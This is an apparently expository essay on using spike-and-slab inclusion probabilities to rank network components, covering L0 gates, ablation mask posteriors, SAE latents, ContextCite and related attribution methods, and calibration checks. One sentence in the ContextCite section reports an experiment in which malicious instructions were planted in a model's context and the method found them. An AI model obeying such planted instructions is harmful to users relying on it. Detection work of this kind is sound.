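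The evidence that the new rule is better than the old one is mixed. On the simulated data, the new rule kept 12 of 40 neurons, while Jantre and colleagues' original method kept eight and predicted slightly better. On concrete strength data, the new rule kept fewer neurons and reduced the error from 7.9 to 6.3. But the baseline figures match those Jantre and colleagues had published for networks with a different activation function, so the improvement may not come from the rule.

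Ekwe and colleagues also checked calibration. On the simulated data, intervals meant to contain 95 percent of the outcomes contained 93.4 percent, while on the digits the network was overconfident. These checks test the final network's predictions, not the neurons' inclusion probabilities. Because of the final retraining, the neurons in the finished network also aren't the ones the method scored. Ekwe and colleagues warn that the factorised approximation could settle on a poor solution and pick the wrong neurons, and that the method doesn't yet extend to transformers.

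### From a slab to a fixed price

A simpler way to remove parts of a network is to multiply each weight by a gate that can close. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) minimizes the average prediction loss plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_j \pi_j$, where $\pi_j$ is the probability that gate $j$ is open. This "L0" penalty adds a fixed amount for every open gate, regardless of the weight's size. It has no explicit slab, but an appendix derives it from a spike-and-slab prior.

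The derivation starts from the quantity that variational inference minimizes. With a spike-and-slab prior on the weights $\theta$ and gates $z$, it is

$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid\theta)] \;+\; \sum_j \text{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big) \;+\; \sum_j \pi_j\,\text{KL}\big(q(\theta_j\mid z_j=1)\,\|\,p(\theta_j\mid z_j=1)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions, $q$ is the approximation, and $p$ is the prior when it is not conditioned on data. The first term measures how badly the network fits the data. The second measures how far the gate probabilities have moved from $\omega$. The third measures, for each open gate, how much information it takes to get from the slab to the fitted distribution of that weight.

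Louizos and colleagues then give each weight a single optimized value and replace its slab cost with a constant, $\lambda$. They justify the constant by imagining a slab that adapts to each weight so that the cost is always $\lambda$. Finally, they drop the second term, which is never negative, and this leaves the L0 penalty.

For one component with known noise and an orthogonal design, the effect of these changes can be worked out exactly. With the second term kept, the best gate probability satisfies

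$$\log\frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_j} = \log\frac{\omega}{1-\omega} + \frac{z_j^2}{2} - \lambda,$$

where $z_j$ is again the estimate's distance from zero in standard errors. This is nearly the formula for the PIP, with $\lambda$ in place of the slab's penalty of $\tfrac12\log(1+x)$. With the second term dropped, no intermediate probability is optimal. The gate is fully open if $z_j^2/2$ exceeds $\lambda$ and fully closed if it doesn't. The table applies both versions to the estimate of 0.2 from 200 runs, at even prior odds.

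| $\lambda$ | Matching slab variance $c$ | Gate probability, second term kept | Gate probability, second term dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2.65 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 4.95 | 100 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 7.25 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0 |

The third column almost reproduces the PIPs under the four slabs, so choosing $\lambda$ amounts to choosing a slab width. If $\lambda$ is zero, every gate probability is at least one half, the same failure as in local empirical Bayes. Louizos and colleagues point out that anyone interested in the gates' uncertainty should keep the second term. Without it, a gate probability near 1 shows only that including the component reduced the loss by more than the penalty for including it.

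In practice, gradient-based training needs smooth quantities, so each gate is a random number between 0 and 1 that can land exactly on 0 or 1. After training, a fixed formula replaces the random gate. With Louizos and colleagues' settings, this fixed gate closes when the random gate's probability of being nonzero falls below 0.31. A researcher who read that probability as a PIP would be applying an unusual cutoff without knowing it.

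Their results show how much inclusion depends on the penalty for keeping a component. In a digit network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, they set a penalty of 0.1 per weight on the scale of the total log-probability of the data. An input's gate controls 300 weights, so keeping the input adds a penalty of 30, while a neuron in the last hidden layer has a gate that controls ten weights and adds only 1. Training kept 219 inputs, 214 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second. When they set a separate penalty for each layer, training kept 266, 88 and 33, so two thirds of the last hidden layer went from included to excluded, and the error rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent.

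A researcher can also train only the gates and leave a finished network's weights fixed, so that the result describes the existing network. In the three-component case, where A, B and C have coefficients of 3.2, 1.0 and 0.2, suppose training maximizes the fitted output minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each open gate. A penalty of 0.1 keeps all three components, 0.5 closes C, and 2 closes B as well. Keeping the second term with a penalty of 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.94, 0.62 and 0.43. With no penalty, the probabilities are 0.96, 0.73 and 0.55, exactly as in the mask posterior.

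### A probability for every mask

Nam and colleagues computed the mask posterior, which they call the ablation mask distribution, for a small network that predicts which of 2,896 features apply to each of 350 animals. One of the network's inputs names a task, meaning one of 36 classes of feature to report, and 24 units encode that task. They ablated these units by setting them to zero, and inferred which masks go with good performance, using the trained network's answers as data. Their posterior has no slab and no penalty for keeping a unit.

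With 24 units there are about 16.8 million masks. Evaluating all of them for the 36 tasks took nearly 100 GPU-hours. Each additional unit doubles the work, so 40 units would take one GPU about 750 years.

To rank units, Nam and colleagues take the probability $p$ that a unit is on and compute its "importance":

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The importance is 0 when $p$ is one half and 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1, so a unit that harms performance can rank as high as one that helps. In the three-component case, the importance is 0.76 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.007 for C. In the animal network, importance correlated with the units' activations at 0.66, but many highly active units had low importance, so a ranking by activation would have put some units of low importance near the top.

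Ranking units one by one leaves out how they act together. Nam and colleagues measured this by comparing the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the whole mask distribution with the sum of the separate units' entropies. The two differed by only 4.6 percent, so units were on or off almost independently of one another. But each unit takes part in many tasks, so knowing whether a single unit was on reduced the uncertainty about the task by only about 4 percent, while knowing the whole mask reduced it by 83 percent.

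### Accuracy or odds

If all masks are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule weights each one by the probability of a correct answer under it. Nam and colleagues found these weights too similar to be useful, because a mask with 95 percent accuracy gets only about twice the weight of one with 50 percent. They therefore weighted each mask by its odds, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the mask's accuracy, which raises the ratio to 19 to 1. They also considered a binomial likelihood, which treats each of the network's 1,013,600 predictions as a separate trial. With so many trials, a few nearly perfect masks receive all the probability.

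The three-component case shows how much this choice matters. The table gives the probability that each component is on if we treat the fitted outputs as log-odds of a correct answer.

| Weight given to each mask | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct answer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Probability of 100 correct answers in a row | 0.996 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
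| Probability of a million correct answers in a row | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even A looks almost unused when the weight is plain accuracy, and C looks as essential as A when the weight is based on a million trials. Like the slab, the weighting changes how far the same data move a probability from its starting value. It has less effect on the ranking. If the components' effects add up, any weight that increases with performance ranks them by their coefficients. If the components interact, different weights can produce different rankings, because some weights depend mostly on the best masks and others on the worst.

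Odds are a reasonable compromise, but they don't follow from Bayes' rule, so the result is no longer strictly the probability of a mask given a correct answer. Nam and colleagues defend odds partly by pointing out that they agree better with other measures. The distances between tasks had a correlation of 0.89 with those from cosine similarity, a standard comparison of activations, when they used odds, and 0.66 when they used accuracy. This is weak support, because the method is meant to improve on measures based only on activations.

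The order in which the network learned its tasks is better evidence. It had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.75 with the entropy measures when Nam and colleagues used odds, but the version using accuracy did not capture this relationship. This result comes from one small network, and the best weighting for a language model could be different.

### A learned sampler

To avoid running every mask, Nam and colleagues trained a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a separate network that starts with all units on and, at each step, either switches one off or stops. Training adjusts these choices until the network produces each finished mask with roughly the right probability. The GFlowNet needed about 1 percent of the computing time of the exact calculation.

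The sampler's distribution was close to the exact one but measurably different. Nam and colleagues drew 100,000 masks from the sampler and scored their agreement with the exact distribution on three measures. The score fell within the range expected from sampling noise alone for 10 of the 36 tasks on the most lenient measure, and for six and three tasks on the other two. These tests compare whole distributions over masks. The error in each unit's own probability would be more informative for a ranking, and it could well be smaller.

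Nam and colleagues considered MCMC unsuitable for three reasons. Flipping one unit can change performance abruptly, dependence between units slows down samplers that update one at a time, and a chain can't generalize from one mask to similar ones. The second reason matters little for their own network, where the units were almost independent. If the units were fully independent, every Gibbs sweep would produce an independent draw. A thousand sweeps would use 24,000 masks, 0.14 percent of the total, and estimate each unit's probability with a standard error of at most 0.016. A simple sampler might therefore have done well here, though Nam and colleagues report no such comparison. Their argument is stronger for networks whose components back each other up. However, the GFlowNet becomes harder to train as the number of units grows.

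The framework could be applied to attention heads without changing the mathematics, but the experiments cover only this one network.

### Inclusion probabilities for SAE latents

Unlike the mask posterior, an ablation regression gives probabilities that grow more certain with more data. SAE latents call for a few extra decisions. Write $\mathbf{h}$ for a layer's activation vector, $a_j$ for the activation of latent $j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ for its fixed direction. The SAE's reconstruction, $\sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$, never matches $\mathbf{h}$ exactly, so using it in place of $\mathbf{h}$ would change the model's behavior before any ablation. It is safer to subtract the ablated latents from the original vector:

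$$\mathbf{h}(m) = \mathbf{h} - \sum_j (1-m_j)\,a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

With every latent on, the model then runs exactly as usual. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place, so the regression can't detect any role it plays.

The researcher chooses a behavior and a measure of it, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. They then choose closely matched prompts that activate many of the same latents. They use a pilot study to set the slab, and give each prompt its own intercept in the main regression.

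The formula for one component gives a rough estimate of how many runs are needed. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate latents, of which about ten matter, so $\omega = 0.01$. The standard deviation is 1 for the noise in a single run and 0.3 for the slab. The table shows how many runs give a latent a 90 percent chance of a PIP above one half.

| True effect of the latent | Runs, half of the latents off | Runs, 10 percent of the latents off |
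|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 380 | 1,050 |
| 0.2 | 2,450 | 6,800 |
| 0.1 | 10,500 | 29,000 |
| 0.05 | 45,000 | 125,000 |

Halving the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. On the log-probability scale, finding latents that change the probability of the answer by about 10 percent takes 10,500 runs with half of the latents switched off. Switching off fewer latents keeps the model closer to normal operation but takes nearly three times as many runs. Most of these run counts are feasible, since they are below the 50,000 ablations that Shah and colleagues ran on one image classifier.

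The table assumes perfectly balanced masks. With random masks and a least-squares fit, the researcher should add about one run per candidate latent, which raises the smallest entry from 380 to around 1,400. Correcting for multiplicity adds fewer runs than one might expect. If there were 100,000 candidates and still only ten mattered, the same formula would give about 15,500 runs for an effect of 0.1. But the study would then have far fewer runs than latents, so the formula would no longer apply, and the result would depend much more on the prior and the sampler.

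The choice of prompts can matter even more. If a latent is active on only 5 percent of the prompts, the rest provide no information about it, and the study needs 20 times as many runs, or 210,000 instead of 10,500 for an effect of 0.1. Using only prompts on which the latent is active avoids most of the extra runs, but the PIP then applies only to prompts of that kind.

When masks are balanced and latents are always active, the PIPs rank the latents in the same order as their absolute coefficients, so the prior is useful mainly for deciding where to cut off the list. The prior also makes a ranking possible when there are fewer runs than latents.

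The ranking also depends on how the SAE divides the model's activity. Suppose one SAE has a single latent with an effect of 0.2, while a larger SAE splits it into two latents with effects of 0.1 each. Detecting either one takes about four times as many runs as detecting the original. After 2,450 runs, both could have low PIPs even though the model relies on the pair as much as on the original latent. If the two latents always fire together, the researcher can give them a single switch, which restores the effect of 0.2.

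## Can the sources of an answer be ranked by inclusion probability?

When a language model answers a question from retrieved documents, a reader may want to know which passages led to a particular sentence in the answer. Researchers call this task context attribution.

### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, treated the task as an ablation regression. Their method, ContextCite, has four steps:

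1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and let the model answer with all of them present.
2. Delete each source with probability one half.
3. Compute the probability $p$ that the model would produce its original answer from what is left. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random deletions.
4. Fit a lasso that predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ from which sources were present, and use each source's coefficient as its score.

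In step 3, the model scores the original answer without writing a new one, so the same runs can be used for every sentence of the answer. For a long answer, $p$ is tiny, so the log-odds in step 4 almost equal the log-probability.

In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. This is possible because usually few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the answer's probability at least twofold, and they typically found only a few. The number of ablations needed then grows with the number of relevant sources, but only with the logarithm of the total. *The Query Channel* (2026) gives a matching lower limit. Finding $k$ relevant sources among $d$ takes about $k\log_2(d/k)$ bits, or 11 bits for two among 98. If each run supplies at most half a bit, any method needs at least about 23 runs to find them reliably.

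Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways, using two language models, two question-answering data sets and one data set of news summaries. The first test deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sources and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. The second makes new random ablations, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and computes the rank correlation between predictions and results. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and deleting one source at a time. It also predicted the results of new ablations well, though less well when the sources were single words. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time.

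*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the first test with 40 runs per answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, deleting ContextCite's top sentence lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.43, compared with 0.02 for a random sentence. *TracLLM* (2025) found that ContextCite performed suboptimally on long contexts.

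### Cheaper scores

Thirty-two extra runs for every answer are expensive. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues replaced them with a method called AT2, which reads a source's score from the model's attention weights. An attention weight measures how strongly a head draws on an earlier token. A plain average over all heads is a good guide to influence in some models and a poor one in others, so AT2 learns a coefficient for each head:

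$$\text{score of source } s = \sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_h \times (\text{attention from the answer to } s \text{ in head } h).$$

Learning the coefficients $\theta_h$ took 32 ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer took less than half as long as a single run. Training and then scoring this way takes less total computing time than running 32 ablations per answer once there are more than about 2,000 answers to score. On both tests, AT2 performed about as well as a separate regression with many ablations, even when its training examples came from a general data set.

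*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for a different measure, the effect of deleting one source while keeping all the others. Computing this effect directly takes one run per source. The paper's algorithm estimates all the effects to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, using a number of model calls that grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the number of sources. Each call also computes derivatives, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the guarantee holds only if interactions between sources are suitably weak.

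None of these methods gives the probability that a source has no effect. AT2 doesn't even produce the data needed to estimate that probability, because it runs no ablations for the answer in question. Its scores could still set a separate prior inclusion probability for each source, as Skinner and colleagues do with a language model's grades.

### Replacing the lasso

ContextCite's data are already in the right form for a spike-and-slab prior, so the change affects only step 4 and requires no new runs of the language model:

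1. Choose the prior inclusion probability $\omega$. Someone who expects two of ten passages to matter would set it to 0.2.
2. Choose the slab on the log-odds scale. With a slab standard deviation of 2, a typical relevant passage multiplies or divides the odds of the answer by up to about seven.
3. For every subset of passages, compute how probable the recorded outputs are if only those passages have effects, and multiply by the subset's prior probability.
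4. Divide by the total, then add up the probabilities of the subsets that contain a passage to get its PIP.

Ten passages have only 1,024 subsets, so a computer can go through all of them. With 98 sentences, the researcher needs a sampler.

Since the prompt and the answer are fixed, all the noise comes from interactions and other departures from a plain sum. The regression can treat this noise as random only because the researcher drew the masks at random. With ten passages, this works for 64 of the 1,024 possible masks. If the researcher ran all 1,024, the average effects would be known exactly, so the usual standard errors would no longer measure any real uncertainty about them.

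### Ten passages, two of which matter

In an illustrative example, a researcher runs 64 balanced masks over ten passages, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so each estimated effect has a standard error of 0.25. The true effects are 3 for passage 3, 1 for passage 7 and zero for the rest. The prior is the one just described.

| Passage | Least-squares estimate | Lasso, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Lasso, $\lambda = 0.1$ | PIP |
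|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.10 | 3.06 | 2.70 | >0.99 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 8 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

All four methods rank the passages in the same order, as they must with balanced masks and a shared prior, but they support different conclusions about passage 4. Its lasso coefficient of 0.41 is half that of passage 7, which suggests a modest but real influence. Its PIP of 0.13 is below the prior value of 0.2, so the data are slight evidence against any influence.

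The lasso selects exactly the right two passages if $\lambda$ is between about 0.11 and 0.21, but a reader can't tell that from a single fit. ContextCite uses a penalty of 0.01, which leaves nine of the ten passages with nonzero coefficients when applied directly to the numbers in the table. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) used the same nominal penalty to explain a classifier of electrical signals, and 86 of 150 explanations were all zeros. The penalty was much stronger there because the outcome was a probability, which can vary only between 0 and 1. A zero from the lasso may therefore reflect the units of the outcome. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) picks the penalty by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out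 masks. That removes the arbitrary choice, but the penalty that predicts best often keeps some passages that have no effect.

The PIP depends on the slab, though not very much in this example. When the slab standard deviation increases from 0.5 to 10, the PIP falls from 0.92 to 0.67 for passage 7 and from 0.29 to 0.03 for passage 4. A cutoff of one half selects the same two passages throughout that range.

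A coefficient is still necessary because the PIP doesn't measure effect size. Passage 3 multiplies the odds of the answer by about 22 and passage 7 by only 2.3, yet their PIPs are close. *Which Text Matters* therefore reports, beside each PIP, the share of the model's fitted variation that comes from that term. In the example, that share is about 94 percent for passage 3 and 6 percent for passage 7.

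The spike-and-slab fit is most useful for supporting claims that passages did not matter. The PIPs of the eight rejected passages sum to 0.41, which is the expected number of missed effects, and the probability that none of the eight matters is 0.65. More masks are needed to claim that the answer did not depend on any of them. The same calculation gives the probability that no passage matters at all, and *Which Text Matters* recommends this as an overall check. If no passage matters, a language model's answer came from its training rather than from the documents. If all ten estimates were exactly zero, 64 masks would raise the probability that no passage matters from 0.11 to 0.74.

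### Where deletion misleads

Retrieved documents often repeat each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that ContextCite's linear model fails when many sources contain the same fact, because the answer changes only if all of them are removed. A spike-and-slab prior has the same problem, as it does with heads that back each other up. If five passages contain the same fact, worth 3 on the log-odds scale, each would have a PIP of about 0.04 in the setting above, and the analysis would reject all five even though the answer depends entirely on them. Using a single switch for passages with the same content avoids this.

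Earlier parts of the answer can also make a source's effect hard to detect. For example, the answer might be "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite scores the second sentence with the first still in place. Because the second sentence follows from the first, deleting the passage with the birth date may hardly affect it.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deleting passages could show if a claim came from the passage it cited. ContextCite, with 64 ablations per claim, scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting passages one at a time did somewhat better, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. The paper attributes these results to the fact that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, so it doesn't show which answer the passage favored. More precise statistics on the same deletions would not solve this problem, and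 a PIP would probably do no better.

*BERAG* (2026) also applies Bayes' rule to documents, but it runs the model on each document separately and updates each document's probability as the model generates the answer. These probabilities sum to 1 because they describe which single document best accounts for the answer so far. Passages 3 and 7 therefore couldn't both have probabilities near 1, as they can with PIPs.

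### Bayesian explanations without a spike

Bayesian versions of this regression existed before ContextCite. They were based on LIME, which explains one of a classifier's predictions by randomly changing parts of the input and fitting a linear model to the results. LIME gives more weight to changes that leave the input close to the original. KernelSHAP uses weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit. ContextCite is essentially LIME with equal weights.

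In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) turned LIME and KernelSHAP into BayesLIME and BayesSHAP by giving every coefficient a normal prior with the same variance as the noise. This prior is a slab with $c = 1$ and an inclusion probability fixed at 1. The posterior mean is the usual LIME or KernelSHAP score, and the method adds a credible interval around it, a range that contains the effect with a stated probability. Slack and colleagues computed 95 percent intervals from 100 perturbations and checked them against estimates from 10,000. Across 13 sets of inputs, the BayesLIME intervals contained these estimates 91 to 97 percent of the time, and the BayesSHAP intervals 88 to 98 percent.

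They also derived how many more perturbations a user needs. After $S$ perturbations with an average squared error of $s^2$ and an average weight of $\bar\pi$, the number still to run is

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z_\alpha)^2} - S,$$

where $W$ is the desired distance from the estimate to either end of the interval and $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for 95 percent. In the ten-passage example, narrowing the intervals to plus or minus 0.25 would take another 182 masks. On images of the digit 4, the widths obtained this way were close to those requested.

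With this prior, the interval runs from 0.32 to 1.28 for passage 7 and from −0.05 to 0.90 for passage 4. The second interval includes zero, but the posterior probability that the effect is exactly zero is 0, because the prior gives that value no probability. A user can still check whether the effect is large enough to matter. The posterior probability that a passage at least doubles the odds of the answer is 0.67 for passage 7 and 0.13 for passage 4. This may be enough for a short list of passages and plenty of masks. However, this approach does not adjust for how few of the candidates are likely to matter, and that adjustment becomes important with hundreds of sentences.

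*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used a normal prior for another purpose, to include what a user already knows. The prior can be centered on scores from similar inputs or from another explanation method. The final score is a weighted average of this prior guess and the new estimate. If the guess counts as much as 16 perturbations and the user runs 64, it gets a fifth of the weight. This made repeated explanations more consistent, since the guess doesn't change with the random draws. This prior has no point mass at zero either.

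Most of the later work has tried to choose perturbations better. BayesLIME favored those whose outcomes it could predict least well. *Select Wisely and Explain* (2021) applied active learning, in which earlier results determine the next query. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) kept the BayesLIME prior and picked the perturbations expected to reduce uncertainty about the coefficients the most. The number of perturbations this method needs grows in proportion to the number of features, a disadvantage compared with sparse methods, for which it can grow with the logarithm of the number of features. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists further variants, including one that models local nonlinearity along with uncertainty.

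Pan and colleagues applied the normal prior to context attribution. Before each run, their method draws a set of coefficients from the current posterior and keeps the passages whose drawn coefficient is positive. With 40 runs on HotpotQA, deleting its top sentence lowered the average log-probability by 0.52, compared with 0.43 for ContextCite's top sentence. On 200 questions with human-marked evidence, its top sentence was part of that evidence 78 percent of the time. The design is good at finding the best passages but less suited to testing them, because once a passage looks helpful it is almost always included, which leaves few runs without it for comparison.

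*Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses inclusion indicators and produces local explanations with credible intervals. But the indicators belong to the network's own weights, so the method works only for networks trained with them.

### Training examples as sources

ContextCite closely follows datamodels, an earlier method in which the sources are training examples. Datamodels are built by training a model on each of many random subsets of the training data, then regressing the output for one test case on which examples were present. A spike-and-slab prior could replace the lasso here as well, but each observation requires training a model from scratch. Collecting ten thousand observations is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Liaw and colleagues describe an algorithm by Gunn (2026) that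 predicts the effect of removing $k$ chosen subsets to within $\varepsilon$, using a number of training runs that grows roughly as $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$. The algorithm predicts outputs but does not identify which examples matter.

The larger difficulty is that a prediction may depend on thousands of examples, each with a tiny effect. In an invented case, 5,000 of 50,000 training examples have effects of plus or minus 0.01, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Together, these 5,000 examples explain about 11 percent of the variation in the output. After 10,000 training runs on random halves of the data, the standard error of each effect is at least 0.02, twice the size of the effect. Suppose $\omega$ is correctly set to 0.1 and an example's estimate equals its true effect. With a slab standard deviation of 1, its PIP is about 0.003, which would wrongly rule the example out. With a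 slab standard deviation of 0.01, which fits the real effects, the PIP is 0.09, close to the prior value of 0.1. It would take 640,000 training runs for the estimates to be four standard errors from zero.

Grouping the examples makes the question easier. If the researcher divides them at random into 50 groups of 1,000 and includes or excludes each group as a whole, a typical group has a total effect of about 0.1, which is five standard errors after the same 10,000 runs. Grouping the examples by source would be more informative, and the effects might be larger if examples from the same source tend to push the output in the same direction.

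## Does a high inclusion probability show that the model relies on the component?

In the example with 50,000 training examples, 10,000 training runs were too few to detect effects a hundredth as large as the noise. An ablation takes far less computation than a training run, so a study of heads or neurons can run enough ablations to detect effects that small. Such a study may then give PIPs close to 1 for components that hardly matter.

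A high PIP from an ablation regression means that the component's average effect is probably not zero for the chosen prompts and replacement value. To conclude that the model relies on the component, we also need to know that the effect is large enough to matter and that the probability is calibrated. A PIP computed from recorded activations is weaker evidence, because nobody has tested what happens when the component changes.

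### When almost no effect is exactly zero

Almost no component has an effect of exactly zero, so the number that pass with a Dirac spike depends largely on how many ablations the researcher runs. The table is for a component whose estimated effect stays at 0.02, with $c = 1$, $\sigma = 1$, standardized columns and $\omega = 1/2$. The last column replaces the Dirac spike with a continuous one with a standard deviation of 0.04.

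| Ablations | PIP, Dirac spike | PIP, wide spike |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 2,500 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | >0.999 | 0.04 |

With the Dirac spike, the PIP is lowest at about 2,500 runs, when the estimate is one standard error from zero. It rises above one half at about 25,400 runs. A researcher who stops at 10,000 runs would confidently exclude the component, and one who continues to 100,000 would include it with near certainty.

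The number of components selected for a circuit also grows with the number of runs. Suppose 1,000 components have true effects scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. An inclusion probability cutoff of one half would select about 26 of them after 200 runs, 175 after 10,000, 596 after 100,000 and 853 after a million. Anyone with enough computing time can enlarge the circuit this way by adding runs, whereas an economist with 60 years of data can't add more observations at will.

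SAE latents are a partial exception, because a latent that is inactive on every prompt in the study has an ablation effect of exactly zero. A Dirac spike describes such a latent correctly.

The usual response is to use George and McCulloch's continuous spike and make it wide enough to cover the largest negligible effect. With the spike in the table, whose density crosses the slab's at an effect of 0.1, the component's PIP levels off at 0.04 as the researcher runs more ablations. This solves the problem but has several drawbacks.

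The researcher has to decide how small an effect must be to count as negligible. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used a threshold of 0.001 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability. Of the 756 latent-task pairs that a selection method had picked as important, 208 had estimated ablation effects at or below that threshold. Software may also set the threshold without the user noticing. The prior in *Which Text Matters* sets the spike's variance to 0.00025 times the slab's, so the threshold changes with the slab, as it did in the obesity study.

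The wide spike also makes real effects harder to detect. After 200 runs, an estimate of 0.2 has a PIP of 0.62 with the wide spike and 0.79 with the Dirac spike. Reaching 0.79 with the wide spike takes about 295 runs.

More data does not always make the PIP conclusive. Even with unlimited data, if the prior odds are even, any true effect between about 0.03 and 0.14 has a PIP between 0.05 and 0.95. With that much data, the researcher knows the effect almost exactly, so it would be simpler to report its size.

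Evidence that a component has no effect is also limited, because the Bayes factor against an effect can't exceed the ratio of the slab's standard deviation to the spike's, which is 25 here. At even prior odds, an idle component therefore keeps a PIP of at least 0.038 however many runs are made. If 1,000 such components are all judged to have no effect, the posterior expected number of missed effects is at least 38. A non-local slab would remove this limit, but with a Dirac spike it would still include every nonzero effect given enough runs.

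### Evidence and size

In the ten-passage example, two passages with very different effects had similar PIPs. When studies differ in size, the smaller estimated effect can have the higher PIP. With the Dirac spike and the same slab, an estimate of 0.05 from 10,000 runs has a PIP of 0.9996, while an estimate of 0.5 from 20 runs has a PIP of 0.70.

*Which Text Matters* reports two predictors with about equally strong evidence for inclusion but very different contributions to the model's fit. Its regressions test 45 measures of the language in 224 monthly observations of European Central Bank press conferences, along with indicators for crises and bank presidents, as predictors of inflation forecasts. A sentiment score had a PIP of 0.66 and accounted for 15 percent of the model's fitted variation, while an indicator for the COVID-19 period had a PIP of 0.62 and accounted for only 3 percent.

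A PIP also depends on which other candidates are in the regression. The strongest text measure, a score for how hawkish the bank's opening statement was, had a PIP of 0.841. When the researchers added an earlier value of the forecast as a candidate, using the same press conferences, the score's PIP fell to 0.015, and the earlier forecast accounted for 95 percent of the fitted variation.

Ablation regressions with independent masks largely avoid this problem, because their switches are nearly uncorrelated, but regressions on recorded activations don't.

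### Is the probability calibrated?

If PIPs are calibrated, about 80 percent of the components with PIPs near 0.8 have real effects. The formulas guarantee calibration only if the prior and the noise model are right. The noise in an ablation regression comes from interactions and from differences between prompts, but the calculation treats it as independent random draws with a single variance.

Differences between prompts can make the assumption of independent runs badly wrong. When Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects of the connections in GPT-2-small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. Suppose a component's effect averages zero over all prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a researcher tests it with 20 prompts and 500 masks per prompt, with $\sigma = 1$. The regression gives a standard error of 0.01 because it treats the 10,000 runs as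 independent, but the choice of those 20 prompts adds an error of about 0.022. The component therefore has a 22 percent chance of a PIP above one half, compared with 0.2 percent if the runs were independent. Adding masks on the same prompts makes the problem worse, raising the chance to 63 percent at 5,000 masks per prompt. Using more prompts would fix it.

The misfit can also depend on the masks. Suppose each component is off in 5 percent of the runs, and the noise variance triples when a certain component is off. The usual standard error for that component is then about 38 percent too small. This particular problem disappears if every component is off in half the runs.

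Nobody knows the true effects in a real network well enough to check calibration directly, but a researcher can plant effects whose size is known:

1. Run the ablation study and record the masks and outputs.
2. Add 200 extra switches that have no connection to the network, and set each one at random in every run.
3. Give each extra switch an effect with probability $\omega$. Draw the size of the effect from the slab, and add it to the recorded output whenever the switch is on.
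4. Compute PIPs for all the components and extra switches together. Then group the extra switches by PIP, and compare each group's average PIP with the share of its switches that have planted effects.

Steps 2 to 4 require no new runs of the network, so the researcher can repeat them many times. If 100 extra switches have PIPs near 0.8, the share with planted effects has a standard error of 0.04, which is small enough to notice a serious problem. Fava and Lopes ran a small version of this test when they added two random columns, with no planted effects, to economic data.

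It is worth planting effects at other rates as well, to see how far the PIPs go wrong if the assumed $\omega$ is wrong.

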